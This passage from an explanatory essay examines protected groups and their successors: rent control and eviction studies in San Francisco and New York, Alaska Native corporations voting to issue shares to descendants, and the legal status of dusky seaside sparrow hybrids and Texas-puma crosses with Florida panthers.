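| 2000–2004 | 18.3% | 21.8% |
| 2005 onward | 11.4% | 12.8% |

Rent control helped tenants stay in their apartments, and most of those it kept there would otherwise have left the city. But attrition was fast in both groups. Nearly four-fifths of the protected tenants had gone by the early 2000s, so a landlord who waited would usually have recovered the apartment within about ten years.

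Some landlords apparently did not wait for protected tenants to leave. In the areas where house prices rose fastest, rent control made tenants aged 40 to 65 less likely to stay if they had lived in their apartments for less than four years. Older tenants with longer tenancies were most likely to stay in those same areas. Diamond and colleagues infer that landlords tried hardest to remove tenants where the landlords had most to gain. The economists could not observe why each tenant left, and some tenants probably took money to go. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they describe payments to departing tenants as common and sometimes large.

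Landlords also took apartments off the rental market. The number of renters living in the newly controlled buildings fell by 15 percent, mainly because owners sold apartments to people who would live in them or replaced the buildings. The fall was 21 percent where prices rose fastest and 11 percent elsewhere. Diamond and colleagues conclude that the lost supply probably raised rents across the city, although they did not measure this directly. If so, future renters, who had no vote, paid for the protection of the people renting in 1994 through higher rents.

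#### Eviction notices

Geddes and Holz (2022), in *Rational Eviction*, looked for evidence that landlords were pushing tenants out. They compared San Francisco's 25 zip codes before and after the vote, expecting evictions to rise most where the most apartments became controlled. Every 1,000 newly controlled apartments brought 12.05 more eviction notices a year and 4.6 more claims of wrongful eviction. In an average zip code, notices rose by 82 percent and claims by more than 120 percent.

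The kinds of notice that increased support their explanation. Landlords sent many more notices saying that they or a relative wanted to move in, a decision they control, while notices for unpaid rent or nuisance hardly changed. The increase was also larger in poorer zip codes (15 extra notices per 1,000 apartments, compared with 9 in richer ones), as one would expect if landlords target tenants who are less able to fight.

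An owner who evicts a tenant in order to move in has to stay for three years, and may not relet the apartment at a higher rent before then. But according to Geddes and Holz, the city's Rent Board audits only a tenth of apartments each year, and the fee for overcharging is at most $1,000 a month. The landlord in the example would gain $1,500 a month by breaking the rule, so the fee alone would not deter them even if the board caught every offender. Offenders can also be jailed for up to six months.

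An important weakness of the figures is that the Rent Board receives notices only for controlled apartments. In 1994, landlords filed 1,068 notices for 122,052 such apartments, or about 9 per 1,000. At the same rate, the newly controlled apartments would have added about 9 notices per 1,000 to the records without any landlord behaving differently. Most of the 12.05 could then come from better records. Geddes and Holz reply that the rate for all controlled apartments had risen to 15 per 1,000 by 1997. But market rents were also rising, which gave every landlord with a controlled apartment a stronger reason to evict.

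The published version of the study is more compatible with a real effect. NLIHC's *The Impact of Rent Control Expansion in San Francisco on Evictions* (2025), a summary by a housing advocacy group, reports the results as 20.07 extra notices and 7.63 extra claims per 1,000 apartments. Over six years, that is about one extra notice for every eight apartments. The percentage increases are almost the same as in the draft, which suggests the economists now count fewer apartments as newly controlled. Neither version shows how large corporate landlords would respond, since the vote affected only small buildings, whose owners can more easily move in themselves.

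Eviction notices can increase even as tenants stay longer. Before the vote, the owner of a small building could get rid of a tenant by raising the rent, which left no notice in the records. Afterwards, the owner had to pay the tenant to leave or evict them, and many tenants who would have left over a rent increase stayed.

#### Why one study has two results

Gardner and Asquith (2025), in *The Effect of Rent Control Status on Eviction Filing Rates*, compared buildings on either side of the 1979 construction cutoff. They estimated that rent control makes a tenant 127 percent more likely to receive an eviction notice in a given year. The estimate in an earlier version of the study was 240 percent.

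The earlier version used 21,806 eviction notices and the later one 13,887, with the same number of property records. The estimated effect fell by more than three-quarters, from 1.3 extra notices per 100 apartments a year to 0.3. The percentage increase only halved because the comparison rate also fell, from about 0.54 notices per 100 apartments to 0.24. These comparison rates are calculated by dividing each effect by its percentage increase.

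The abstract of the 2025 version does not explain the change. Having 36 percent fewer notices would not by itself cut the comparison rate by more than half, so the method probably changed too. The increase of 3 notices per 1,000 apartments is more informative than either percentage, and is much lower than Geddes and Holz's estimates for different buildings and years. Gardner and Asquith attribute the increase to state laws that gave owners both a reason and the legal means to evict. They do not think rent control always has this effect.

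### Choosing tenants who will leave soon

The 1994 vote protected tenants who had already moved in. A landlord who knows the rules in advance can also choose which tenants to accept. Basu and Emerson (2000), in *The Economics of Tenancy Rent Control*, argue that if there is any inflation, landlords will prefer tenants who stay only briefly.

Their argument assumes that the landlord sets the first rent freely but can't raise it or evict the tenant afterwards. Inflation then reduces the real value of the rent every year until somebody new arrives. Basu and Emerson (2001), in *Efficiency Pricing, Tenancy Rent Control and Monopolistic Landlords*, calculate what an endless series of tenants is worth today if each stays t years and starts at a real rent of $1 a year:

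v(t) = (1 − exp(−(g + r)t)) / ((g + r)(1 − exp(−rt)))

If the inflation rate g is 3 percent and the landlord's discount rate r is 5 percent, tenants who each stay two years are worth $19.42 to the landlord, and tenants who each stay 20 years are worth $15.78, almost a fifth less.

Landlords can't easily correct for this with a higher starting rent. They don't know how long an applicant will stay, and applicants who plan to stay a long time have no reason to say so. A higher starting rent drives away people who want the apartment for only a year or two, because they would gain little from the cap, while those who plan to stay for decades will still pay it. A landlord with few competitors may therefore do better by keeping the starting rent low to attract more short-term tenants, even while people are queuing for apartments.

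In this model, tenants differ only in how long they stay, which the landlord has to guess. Real landlords can judge from appearances, and Arnott expects them to choose a student or a young single person over a widow or a married couple with children. He also expects less scrupulous landlords to paint apartments only between tenants, and to speed up departures by ignoring complaints, delaying repairs and starting eviction proceedings over trivial breaches of the lease.

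Arnott still defends this form of control as a reasonable compromise. Landlords can recover some of their later losses by charging more at the start, and tenants gain protection against being forced out by soaring local rents. He thinks most tenants would accept stricter enforcement of their leases in exchange.

### Open and closed lists

San Francisco's rule gives each new tenant the same protection against eviction and later rent increases, starting from the new rent. It is therefore not a snapshot constraint on tenants, and a departure does not reduce the number of protected people. The landlord gains only because the new tenant's protection starts at a higher rent, and will have the same reason to want that tenant gone if market rents keep rising.

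The city's list of controlled buildings, however, is closed to any built after 1979, and it shrinks over time. After the vote, the number of renters living in controlled apartments in the affected buildings eventually fell by about 25 percent. The number of renters overall fell by less, because some owners replaced old rental buildings with new ones that were exempt.

New York's oldest form of rent control comes much closer to protecting a fixed group of people. According to the New York City Bar Association's *Rent Controlled Housing*, it covers tenants who have lived continuously in a pre-1947 building since before July 1, 1971. For buildings with fewer than three apartments, the Metropolitan Council on Housing, a tenants' group, gives an earlier date of April 1, 1953. The only people who can join the protected group are relatives who take over a tenancy.

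A 1971 state law ended rent control for any apartment whose tenant left voluntarily from then on. It was meant to cover tenants who chose to leave, but it also rewarded landlords who paid tenants to go. According to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board's *Changes to the Rent Stabilized Housing Stock in NYC in 2025* (2026), the number of controlled apartments has since fallen from over a million to 24,020, about 1 percent of the city's rental housing.

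The City of New York's *2023 New York City Housing and Vacancy Survey Selected Initial Findings* reports that only 14,050 of the apartments had been continuously occupied since before the 1971 date, down from 16,400 two years earlier. The original group started at a million and has halved about every eight and a half years. The fall between 2021 and 2023 implies a half-life of about nine years, although both counts are survey estimates.

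The rate at which tenants leave has stayed surprisingly steady, but their reasons have probably changed. In the 1970s many tenants would have moved for work or to raise families. Someone who was 25 in 1971 was 77 in 2023, so death and moves into care must now account for much of the decline. The totals do not show how many tenants left because a landlord pressed them to.

Similar groups have formed in New York where owners converted rental buildings into apartments for sale. Under most conversion plans, regulated tenants who do not buy may stay until they choose to leave. When they leave, the apartment usually loses its protection. The New York City Rent Guidelines Board estimates that 54,739 apartments in converted buildings have left rent stabilization, the city's newer and much larger system, since 1994.

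### Passing protection to relatives

The other 9,970 controlled apartments in the 2023 survey had tenants who had moved in after the 1971 date and taken over a relative's tenancy. Without these successors, the total would have been more than 40 percent lower.

DHCR's *Succession Rights* (2023), a fact sheet from the state housing agency, sets out the main condition. A family member keeps the protection if they lived in the apartment with the tenant, as their main home, for the two years before the tenant died or left for good. One year is enough for a family member who is disabled or at least 62. A daughter who cares for her elderly father can take over his controlled apartment if she moved in with him early enough, but not if she only visited every day.

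Succession slows attrition while still limiting who is protected. It also makes household arrangements worth a great deal of money, so landlords contest them. Landlord v. Tenant's *Passing On Apartments* includes the case of a landlord who sued in 2017 to evict a rent-controlled tenant and her roommate, arguing that the apartment was no longer the tenant's main home. The roommate claimed to count as family and lost. In another case, a man said he was born in his father's rent-stabilized apartment in 1986 but failed to prove his right to it.

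When nobody succeeds to a controlled apartment, the next tenant may still gain some protection. Since 2019, controlled apartments in rental buildings with six or more units have moved into rent stabilization when vacated, and 229 apartments did so in 2025. Before 2019, this happened only if the new rent was below a threshold, most recently $2,774.76 a month. Otherwise the apartment left regulation entirely.

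### Making departures less profitable

Tenant advocates argue that San Francisco's problems come from gaps in the law. In *The flaws in Stanford’s anti-rent-control study*, the local news site 48 Hills replies to Diamond and colleagues that rent control raises housing costs only if speculators can evict tenants.

A common remedy is a just-cause rule, which allows eviction only for listed reasons. San Francisco has had one since 1979, with 16 permitted reasons, so it was already in force when eviction notices increased. Such a rule works only if tenants can enforce it. In the opening example, the tenant with a 10 percent chance of winning would be safe only if the penalty for wrongful eviction rose from $40,000 to more than $660,000. If a free lawyer raised her chance to 60 percent, the landlord would lose $3,000 on average by trying to evict her, even with the $40,000 penalty.

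Geddes and Holz recommend legal help of this kind, along with laws against harassment and better enforcement of building codes. Some wider evidence supports such measures. NLIHC's *Implementation of Tenant Protections Associated with Decrease in Eviction Filings* (2023) describes research on US counties from 2001 to 2018 that linked limits on abusive landlord practices to fewer eviction filings. The link with court judgments was less certain.

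Vacancy control reduces the incentive more directly by also limiting the rent a landlord can charge the next tenant. If the next tenant in the example also paid $1,500, the landlord would lose $40,000 by paying the current tenant to leave, and would gain nothing from evicting her. California law prevents cities from adopting vacancy control. New York moved toward it in 2019, when the state ended a rule that let landlords deregulate expensive rent-stabilized apartments once they were vacant. Landlords had deregulated at least 170,386 apartments that way since 1994.

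Landlords say the 2019 law leaves them unable to maintain their buildings. GlobeSt's *NYC Comptroller Pushes Back on Rent Control Vacancies* (2024) reports that two trade groups surveyed the owners and managers of 242,000 apartments, and that one of the groups concluded the law had "wrecked the ability of property owners to pay for the upkeep". When a tenant leaves after forty years, the apartment may need new wiring and a new kitchen. *Taking a look inside the NYC units sitting empty for years* (Fordham, 2026) reports that running a rent-stabilized apartment can cost as much as $1,350 a month. If the legal rent is $1,400, the landlord has $600 a year left over and would need a century to recover the cost of a $60,000 renovation, so may prefer to leave the apartment empty.

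Nobody has established how often this happens. The New York City Comptroller examined the landlords' case, including calls to bring back vacancy decontrol, in *Accurately Assessing and Effectively Addressing Vacancies in NYC’s Rent Stabilized Housing Stock* (2024), and disputed the trade groups' findings. Brand (2026), in *57,000 rent-stabilized apartments sat empty in NYC, housing agency says*, reported a later state count of 57,421 empty rent-stabilized apartments in April 2025, about 8,000 more than a year before. But that total includes apartments between tenants and apartments in new buildings that had not yet been rented for the first time.

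## Alaska Natives born after the 1971 settlement

Under the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971, the people on the original list own shares in corporations that hold land and money for Alaska Natives. Since 1988 they have been able to vote on whether people born later should receive shares too, whereas tenants with protected rents have no say in what protection the next tenant will get.

### The settlement and its cutoff date

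The discovery of oil on Alaska's North Slope in the late 1960s led to plans for a pipeline across the state, but the US government first had to settle land claims that Alaska Natives had been pressing for years. As Blair (2016) explains in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations*, the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 (ANCSA) extinguished those claims. In return, new corporations owned by Alaska Natives received about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations shared the land. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, received only money, and the state dissolved it in 2013.

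To receive shares, a person had to be alive on December 18, 1971, the day the act became law, and in most cases at least one-quarter Alaska Native. Everyone who enrolled got 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also got 100 in a village corporation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012) reports that 78,717 people enrolled in the regional corporations. Another 1,522 people belonged to villages that chose to take over former reserves instead.

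People born after the settlement got no shares of their own. Blair explains that the act settled a legal claim, so Congress compensated the people alive at the time. But the act also ended the claim for everyone born afterwards. A baby born on December 19, 1971, lost any claim to the ancestral land and, unlike a baby born the day before, received nothing in exchange.

The original shareholders are a protected cohort. When one dies, the shares pass to heirs, so the death does not remove protection the way a tenant's departure does. Holders cannot sell their shares, but since 1988 they have been able to give them to close relatives while still alive.

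There appears to be no published count of the living original shareholders, all of whom are now at least 54. The nearest figures come from Bristol Bay Native Corporation (BBNC), in southwestern Alaska, which originally enrolled 5,401 people and now has about 12,000 shareholders. *Bristol Bay Native Corporation’s Journey to Descendant Enrollment* estimates that 60 percent of current shareholders got their shares by gift or inheritance. That would leave about 4,800 original shareholders, nearly nine-tenths of those enrolled, which is hard to believe after half a century.

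White's *A Tradition of Belonging* reports another corporation estimate, that about two-thirds of some 12,000 eligible descendants already hold inherited or gifted shares. This implies that at most 4,000 original shareholders remain, about three-quarters of the first list, and the true number is probably lower.

### Inheriting a few shares

Inheritance divides a fixed number of shares very unevenly. Suppose two people each received 100 shares in 1971. One has a single child, who inherits all 100. The other has five children, who inherit 20 each, and if each of them also has five children, the grandchildren will get four each. Heirs may have to wait until middle age, and a parent can leave everything to one child. Shares that go to a spouse who is neither Native nor descended from a Native carry no vote until they pass to someone who is one or the other.

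White reports that the average Bristol Bay shareholder held 60 to 70 shares in the 1980s and 1990s and holds about 45 today. Hallie Bissett, who directs an association of village corporations, inherited only three shares in Cook Inlet Region, Inc. (CIRI), and her quarterly dividend is sometimes only $20. But directors must be shareholders, and her three shares made her eligible to run for the board, where she won a seat. A descendant who inherits no shares cannot vote or serve on the board.

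Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) reports a case from Utqiagvik, on Alaska's Arctic coast. The village corporation received 340 square miles of land around the town, where housing is scarce, and offers building lots to its original shareholders. Justin Gatten, 37, did not qualify, although he had ten shares from his mother. He was renting an aging hut outside town with his wife and four children. In 2017 the shareholders recommended issuing shares to descendants, but four years later the board was still studying the idea.

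### What new shares cost the existing holders

In the *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988), the US Congress let each corporation's shareholders decide whether to admit people born after the cutoff, rather than admitting them itself. It stated that it had no opinion on how shareholders should balance individual and communal rights. Nobody may receive more than 100 new shares in a corporation this way. A board can propose the change, and holders of a quarter of the votes can generally force a ballot on it by petition. In 1992 Congress also allowed corporations to admit descendants who were less than one-quarter Alaska Native.

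Voting to admit descendants usually means voting for a smaller dividend. Suppose a corporation pays $5 million a year to 5,000 shareholders with 100 shares each, so each gets $1,000. Another 5,000 descendants have no shares. The table shows what happens if the total payout stays the same.

| New shares issued | Each original holder gets | Each descendant gets | Descendants' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
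| None | $1,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 100 per descendant | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| 50 per descendant | $667 | $333 | 33% |
| 20 per descendant | $833 | $167 | 17% |
| 100 per descendant, plus 100 non-voting shares per original holder | $667 | $333 | 50% |

This loss of value per share is called dilution. Whether a family loses overall depends on its size. If every descendant gets 100 shares, each original holder loses $500 and each descendant gains $500. A family with one original holder and one descendant therefore breaks even. With three descendants, the family's income rises by $1,000, and with none, it falls by $500.

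Corporations have reduced the loss in several ways. The simplest is to give descendants fewer shares, as Bristol Bay has done, but this also gives them fewer votes. Giving elders extra non-voting shares avoids that problem. When Sealaska, the regional corporation for southeast Alaska, admitted descendants in 2007, it also approved 100 additional non-voting shares for its elders. In the table, this arrangement costs the original holders no more than giving descendants 50 shares each, but descendants have half the votes. The extra shares also end when the elders die, so the descendants' dividends later rise.

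Most corporations also cancel a descendant's new shares at death, which keeps the total from growing with every generation. Blair adds that this limits how many votes one person can accumulate. But original shares remain inheritable, so two cousins who each receive 50 descendant shares may still be far from equal if one also inherits 100 original shares.

Other corporations issue shares in stages. Doyon, in Alaska's interior, issues 30 shares to a descendant at birth and 70 more at age 18. Ahtna also issues 30 and then 70, but a descendant who has not finished high school must wait until 21 for the 70. Kuukpik, a village corporation on the North Slope, issued 50 shares to each descendant and planned to add five a year for ten years. In the example, a plan like Kuukpik's would reduce an original holder's dividend to $667 at first and to $500 only after a decade.

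According to Bristol Bay Native Corporation's *Descendent Enrollment Details*, published before the vote, the board also expected to declare separate dividends for descendant shares so that existing shareholders would lose less. A descendant's 20 shares might therefore pay less than 20 original shares.

### Early sacrifices and ancestral land

Some original shareholders object to dilution because they gave up income to build the corporations. Afognak, a village corporation with roots in the Kodiak area, now pays about $20,000 a year to someone with 100 shares. Gerad Godfrey, a former director, told Alaska Public Media that this wealth exists because the original shareholders invested their early timber earnings instead of paying them out. Their cousins in another village corporation spent their payouts on boats and four-wheelers.

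Godfrey was born in 1972, too late to enroll, and watched three older siblings receive dividends of thousands of dollars. As a teenager he refused to help his father campaign for a seat on the board, because it was not his corporation. He later inherited some of his grandmother's shares and became a director. He still opposes new shares because descendants can inherit existing ones, and he thinks waiting made him value his shares more.

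Older shareholders may also need the money. In villages with few jobs, some rely on dividends for everyday expenses, and Bissett acknowledges that a cut is frightening for anyone who has already budgeted for them.

The argument from sacrifice is persuasive for profits that the original shareholders chose to reinvest. It is weaker when applied to the land, because their descendants lost the same ancestral claims and did not get shares in return. It also supports smaller payments to descendants more strongly than it supports denying them a vote. Sealaska's non-voting shares for elders show that a corporation can favor its elders financially without reducing anyone else's voting power.

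Many descendants say they care more about the land and their identity than about dividends. Bissett described the "incredible feeling" of attending a first annual meeting with a share in looking after ancestral land. Joe Nelson, Sealaska's chair, argued that Native corporations should make decisions in the interests of the next generations and called the focus on dilution a Western way of thinking.

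Ayyu Qassataq was born after the cutoff and received a few shares from her mother. She asked Sullivan, a reporter for Indian Country Today, who would have the votes in a century. Heirs would have most of them, but some shareholders told GAO they feared that fewer and fewer people would qualify to vote. A larger membership, however, can make it harder to reach a quorum at shareholder meetings.

Admitting descendants also threatens the directors' power. Alaska Public Media notes that these well-paid directors could end up in the minority if descendants had equal votes.

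### How the shareholders voted

By late 2021 about a dozen of the roughly 200 corporations had admitted descendants, including six of the twelve regional ones. Arctic Slope voted to do so first, in 1989. Doyon and northwestern Alaska's NANA followed in the early 1990s, Sealaska in 2007, Ahtna in 2008 and Calista in 2015. Village corporations have been slower, partly because the process requires surveys, meetings, lawyers and actuaries. One of them, Kuukpik, debated the change for six years.

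Opening enrollment has greatly increased membership. By GAO's figures, the five regional corporations that had admitted descendants by 2012 had 90 percent more shareholders than in 1982, compared with 15 percent more at the other seven. Calista, still closed at the time, had shrunk slightly to 12,602 shareholders, even though heirs could divide shares among themselves. According to Sullivan, Calista had more than 34,000 by 2021, six years after it voted to admit descendants.

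Three more regional corporations voted in October 2025. KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants*, a radio interview with the corporation's president, reports a vote of about 86 percent in favor, with turnout of roughly 60 percent. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025) says only that shareholders approved "overwhelmingly". Chugach Alaska Corporation's *Opening the Rolls* confirms shareholder approval but gives no percentage.

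| | Bristol Bay | Bering Straits | Chugach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of vote | October 4 | October 4 | October 11 |
| Who may enroll | All lineal descendants born after the cutoff | All lineal descendants born after the cutoff | Adult children of original shareholders |
| Shares each | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Number of new holders used here | 12,000 | 16,600 | 2,000 |
| Descendant shares as a portion of all votes | 31% | 57% | 34% |

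The last row roughly compares the new shares with the 100 shares for each person first enrolled. The number for Bristol Bay is the corporation's estimate of eligible descendants. Bering Straits has almost 8,300 shareholders and expects that number to triple within five years. Chugach has set aside 100,000 shares for descendants, enough for 2,000 people.

Bering Straits made by far the largest concession. On these figures, holders of descendant shares will outvote holders of the original shares within about five years of enrollment. If the total payout did not grow, the dividend per share would fall by more than half. The corporation hopes to keep dividends steady but told shareholders before the vote that dividends might fall.

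In return, Chugach will also automatically issue 50 non-voting shares in 2037 to each original shareholder who is still alive. The shares are for people aged 65 or over, and all surviving original shareholders will be at least that old by then.

With these votes, nine of the twelve regional corporations have approved descendant enrollment, as BSNC's *Class C & D Enrollment* confirms. The other three are Aleut, CIRI and Koniag. Koniag has offered shares to people who missed the original enrollment, but not to descendants. CIRI announced in 2026 that it had passed 10,000 shareholders, up from 6,264 originally, so its shares are spreading even without a vote to admit descendants.

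### Why the holders agreed

Shareholders have become more willing to admit descendants. In Bristol Bay's surveys, 27 percent supported doing so in 1984, 47 percent in 1994, 69 percent in 2014 and 72 percent in 2024. But in 2014, 50 percent said their support depended on keeping their benefits intact.

BBNC attributes part of the change to the growing number of shareholders who inherited their shares or received them as gifts. Some of these shareholders have relatives who got none. Many also stood to receive new shares, which changes what they would give up by voting yes.

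Bristol Bay has about 540,000 original shares. If all 12,000 eligible descendants enrolled, they would receive 240,000 more. If the total payout stayed the same and was divided equally among all shares, an original shareholder with 100 shares would receive 31 percent less. An eligible heir with 45 shares would have 65 after enrolling and would receive the same amount as before. Eligible heirs with fewer than 45 would gain.

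About 8,000 of the 12,000 existing shareholders were eligible for new shares, so many voters had little to lose. The planned separate dividends would reduce both the original shareholders' losses and the heirs' gains. The original shareholders also had more influence than their numbers alone would give them, because each share carries a vote.

Self-interest explains the earliest decisions less well. When Arctic Slope voted in 1989, most shareholders were probably still original ones, who could not receive descendant shares themselves. But everyone born after the cutoff was then under 18, so the voters, unlike landlords choosing among strangers, were largely deciding about their own children, nieces and nephews. Their generosity may therefore be weak evidence of how a protected group would treat successors it did not know.

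The voting rule also affected a measure's chance of passing. In 1988 Congress required a majority of all votes in the corporation, so staying at home had the same effect as voting no. The current U.S. Code requires only a majority of the shares represented at the meeting, in person or by proxy, unless a corporation sets a higher threshold. Bristol Bay's measure won 86 percent support on a turnout of about 60 percent, which is about 52 percent of all votes, so it would barely have passed under the old rule.

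Leaving the decision to the original shareholders and their heirs has let many descendants in, but often very late. By the time of the 2025 votes, the oldest people excluded by the cutoff were 53. Relatives in different regions also received very different terms, and those without shares had no vote on those terms.

A shareholder vote cannot admit every descendant. In 2022 Sealaska's shareholders dropped the requirement that descendants be at least one-quarter Alaska Native. According to Native News Online, Angela Michaud, who had one share from her grandmother, then received 100 more for her lifetime. But the change applied only to people born after the cutoff. Sealaska's *Update About Ineligible Descendants* (2022) explains that Congress would have to amend the act to admit people born earlier who do not meet the one-quarter requirement. So a man born in 1973 with one Native great-grandparent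 can enroll, but his sister born in 1970 cannot, though she can still inherit shares.

Some votes also create a new closed list. Chugach admits the children of its original shareholders but not their grandchildren, and its 100,000 descendant shares may run out. Arctic Slope faced a similar limit, and Alaska Business reported that the corporation planned to ask shareholders in June 2025 to authorize more shares for future descendants. Admitting the grandchildren at Chugach will take another vote, but their parents can vote in it once they receive their own shares in 2027.

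## The dusky seaside sparrow and its unprotected hybrids

Sealaska's shareholders could vote to admit descendants with less Native ancestry. When the dusky seaside sparrow, a Florida songbird, could continue only through hybrid offspring, US government lawyers decided in 1981 that the hybrids were not protected.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects kinds of animal rather than listed individuals. A purebred dusky seaside sparrow that hatched in 1974 had the same protection as its parents, so for purebred birds the Act works as a tracking constraint. But nobody saw a female after 1975. Without females no purebred chick could hatch, so the protected group could gain no new members, just as if the Act had listed individual birds. The line could survive only if the remaining males bred with females of another kind, and the Act did not settle whether the hybrids would be protected.

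### From 2,000 pairs to a few males

The dusky was a dark sparrow that weighed about an ounce and lived only in Brevard County, on Florida's east coast, in the marshes of Merritt Island and the nearby St. Johns River. Merritt Island originally had about 2,000 pairs, according to a proposal in the Federal Register (1990), the US government's official journal. One naturalist estimated that their number fell by 70 percent between 1942 and 1953, after widespread spraying of the insecticide DDT against mosquitoes. From 1956, mosquito-control projects flooded the salt marshes, and freshwater plants replaced the vegetation the birds needed. On the mainland, the sparrow declined because of drainage, highway construction, ranchers' burning of marshes to improve pasture, and wildfires.

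The government listed the dusky as endangered in March 1967. Surveyors then tracked the decline by counting singing males.

| Year | Merritt Island | St. Johns marshes |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 33–34 | 372 |
| 1970 | 18 | 143 |
| 1972 | 11 | 110 |
| 1974 | 2 | 37 |
| 1976 | 0 | 11 |
| 1978 | 0 | 24 |
| 1979 | 0 | 13 |
| 1980 | 0 | 4 |
| 1981 | 0 | 0 |

The surveys covered different areas, so they show the direction of the decline more reliably than its speed. The decline continued even though the government had created wildlife refuges in both places.

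### Breeding without females

In September 1979, biologists caught three of the 13 males from that year's survey (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 1980). The Federal Register lists three more captures in 1980. By August 1980, the Service knew of only five living duskies, all captive males.

Some biologists proposed to mate the males with females of Scott's seaside sparrow, a similar-looking subspecies from Florida's Gulf coast. They would then mate the hybrid daughters with the surviving dusky males, and do the same with each new generation of daughters. Every such backcross halves the Scott's share of the ancestry, so after n generations the dusky share is

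1 − (1/2)ⁿ

The share of dusky ancestry would be 50 percent in the first generation, 75 percent in the second, 87.5 percent in the third and 97 percent in the fifth. If daughters could breed a year after hatching, five generations would take about five years. But the plan needed a healthy daughter in every generation and a purebred male young enough to mate with her.

The Service announced in *Nation's Most Endangered Species May Become Extinct Within Four Years* (1980) that it would not mate the birds with other subspecies. It would keep searching for a female and might freeze the males' sperm in case it found one. In May 1981 the Interior Department's lawyers concluded that the Act would not protect a dusky hybrid. *The Endangered Species Act* (Hill, 1993) explains that this meant federal money could not be used to produce one.

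In 1982 the Service also decided against releasing hybrids on its refuge, because they were not listed, and agreed to give the birds to another custodian. The birds went to Discovery Island, a zoo at Walt Disney World, where keepers continued the crossbreeding with help from the Florida Audubon Society.

The males were old by then, and breeding went badly. In *Dusky Seaside Sparrow*, Erickson describes one Scott's female that laid 20 eggs in eight clutches. Five eggs hatched and one chick survived. The effort produced five lasting hybrids, and the one with the most dusky ancestry was a female that was seven-eighths dusky.

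The last purebred male died on June 16, 1987, according to the Federal Register (the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Dusky Seaside Sparrow* page gives June 17), which made further backcrossing impossible. Keepers could still have continued the line by mating hybrids with each other, but this could not have made it more dusky, because a chick's share of dusky ancestry is on average midway between its parents' shares. A male at three-quarters and the female at seven-eighths would have had chicks at about 81 percent.

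The last captive hybrids were lost in 1989. The Deseret News' *Dusky seaside sparrow is gone* reports that one died in February and that a thunderstorm ripped open the cages on March 27. The storm killed a second bird, and the other three escaped. Searchers never found them. For almost two years, the dusky's only known descendants had been hybrids, which the Act did not protect.

The final rule removing the dusky from the endangered list appeared on December 12, 1990. Delisting ended the legal protection of its critical habitat, so federal agencies no longer had to consider the sparrow when planning projects in the marshes.

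### The legal reasoning

The department's lawyers had at first thought the Act protected hybrids. In May 1977 they pointed out that its definition of wildlife includes an animal's "offspring", with no exception for offspring of mixed parentage. They also worried that if people could trade freely in hybrids, breeders would take protected animals from the wild to produce them.

Three months later, at the Service's request, the lawyers reversed this opinion. Hybrids might breed with the remaining purebred animals and dilute their genes, or take over the habitat they needed. Congress had passed the Act to save endangered species, so the lawyers concluded that the Act could not require the government to protect something that threatened them. The 1981 opinion applied this policy to the sparrow.

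The policy had some odd results. In 1983 the lawyers denied protection to two hybrids of the red wolf and the gray wolf, although both parent species were on the list. They reasoned that hybrids bred together would not produce purebred wolves of either species. In 1984, however, they let the Service add Canadian caribou to a herd of about 28 in Idaho because both populations belonged to the same subspecies. Hill considers this distinction artificial, since the line between a subspecies and a population may have no scientific basis.

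On December 14, 1990, two days after the final rule on the sparrow was published, the lawyers withdrew all these opinions. Genetic studies had shown that species exchange genes more often than biologists had thought. In the withdrawal memo, they called the status of hybrids "more properly a biological issue than a legal one".

The Federal Register's *Proposed Policy on the Treatment of Intercrosses and Intercross Progeny* (1996) offered a replacement. It would have protected mixed offspring that had the listed parent's characteristic traits and looked and behaved more like that parent's kind than like an intermediate form. Offspring bred in captivity would also have needed an approved recovery plan and genetic plan. The cross had to be intended to make up for genetic losses in a population that human activity had isolated.

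If ancestry is a rough guide to resemblance, the first crosses, which were half dusky, would have failed this test, so even the more generous policy would have left them unprotected. The female that was seven-eighths dusky would probably have passed, provided that the agencies had approved the program.

The proposal did not lead to a general rule. Erwin writes in *Hybridizing Law* that the agencies have instead decided case by case.

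### How distinct the dusky was

Ornithologists treated the dusky as a full species until 1973, when they reclassified it as one of several subspecies of the seaside sparrow. The change did not affect its protection, because the Act covers subspecies too.

Shortly after the last male died, the geneticists Avise and Nelson compared its mitochondrial DNA with that of other seaside sparrows. They found it almost indistinguishable from that of other populations on the Atlantic coast, and suggested that the dusky should not be classed as a separate subspecies. McDonald, who had reviewed the whole group in 1988, thought it should, and the Federal Register distinguishes it by its dark plumage and song.

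The DNA evidence is weaker than it sounds. Mitochondrial DNA is a tiny part of an animal's genetic material, and birds inherit it only from their mothers. Two populations can share it and still differ in the genes that affect color or song.

Backcrossing could never have given the hybrids dusky mitochondrial DNA, because every line began with a Scott's mother. A purity test based on that DNA alone would have classified a bird with 97 percent dusky ancestry as a Scott's sparrow.

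The findings also cast doubt on the choice of mate. Avise and Nelson estimated that the dusky and Scott's lines had been separate for 250,000 to 500,000 years, so a female from elsewhere on the Atlantic coast would probably have been a closer match. If they were right about the dusky, the world lost less in 1987 than the bird's separate name implies, but the government also had less reason to refuse a cross with a neighboring Atlantic sparrow.

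### Texas pumas in Florida

The Florida panther, a subspecies of puma, has been on the endangered list since 1967. By the mid-1990s only 20 to 30 were left, and many had defects caused by inbreeding. In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas among them. Five of the eight produced at least 20 kittens, and the government has treated their mixed descendants as protected Florida panthers.

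Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) examined four decades of data in *Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue*. The table compares panthers born before the release with the most recent group.

| | Before the release | Most recent group |
|---|---|---|
| Kinked tail | 85% | 22% |
| Cowlick on the back | 85% | 19% |
| Undescended testicles (males) | 55% | 7% |
| Effective population size | 2.7 | 62.1 |

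Effective population size measures how fast a population loses genetic variety. A value of 2.7 means the panthers were losing it as fast as an idealized population of about three animals would. The actual number of adults and near-adults had risen to between 120 and 230 by 2023, according to *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity* (Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

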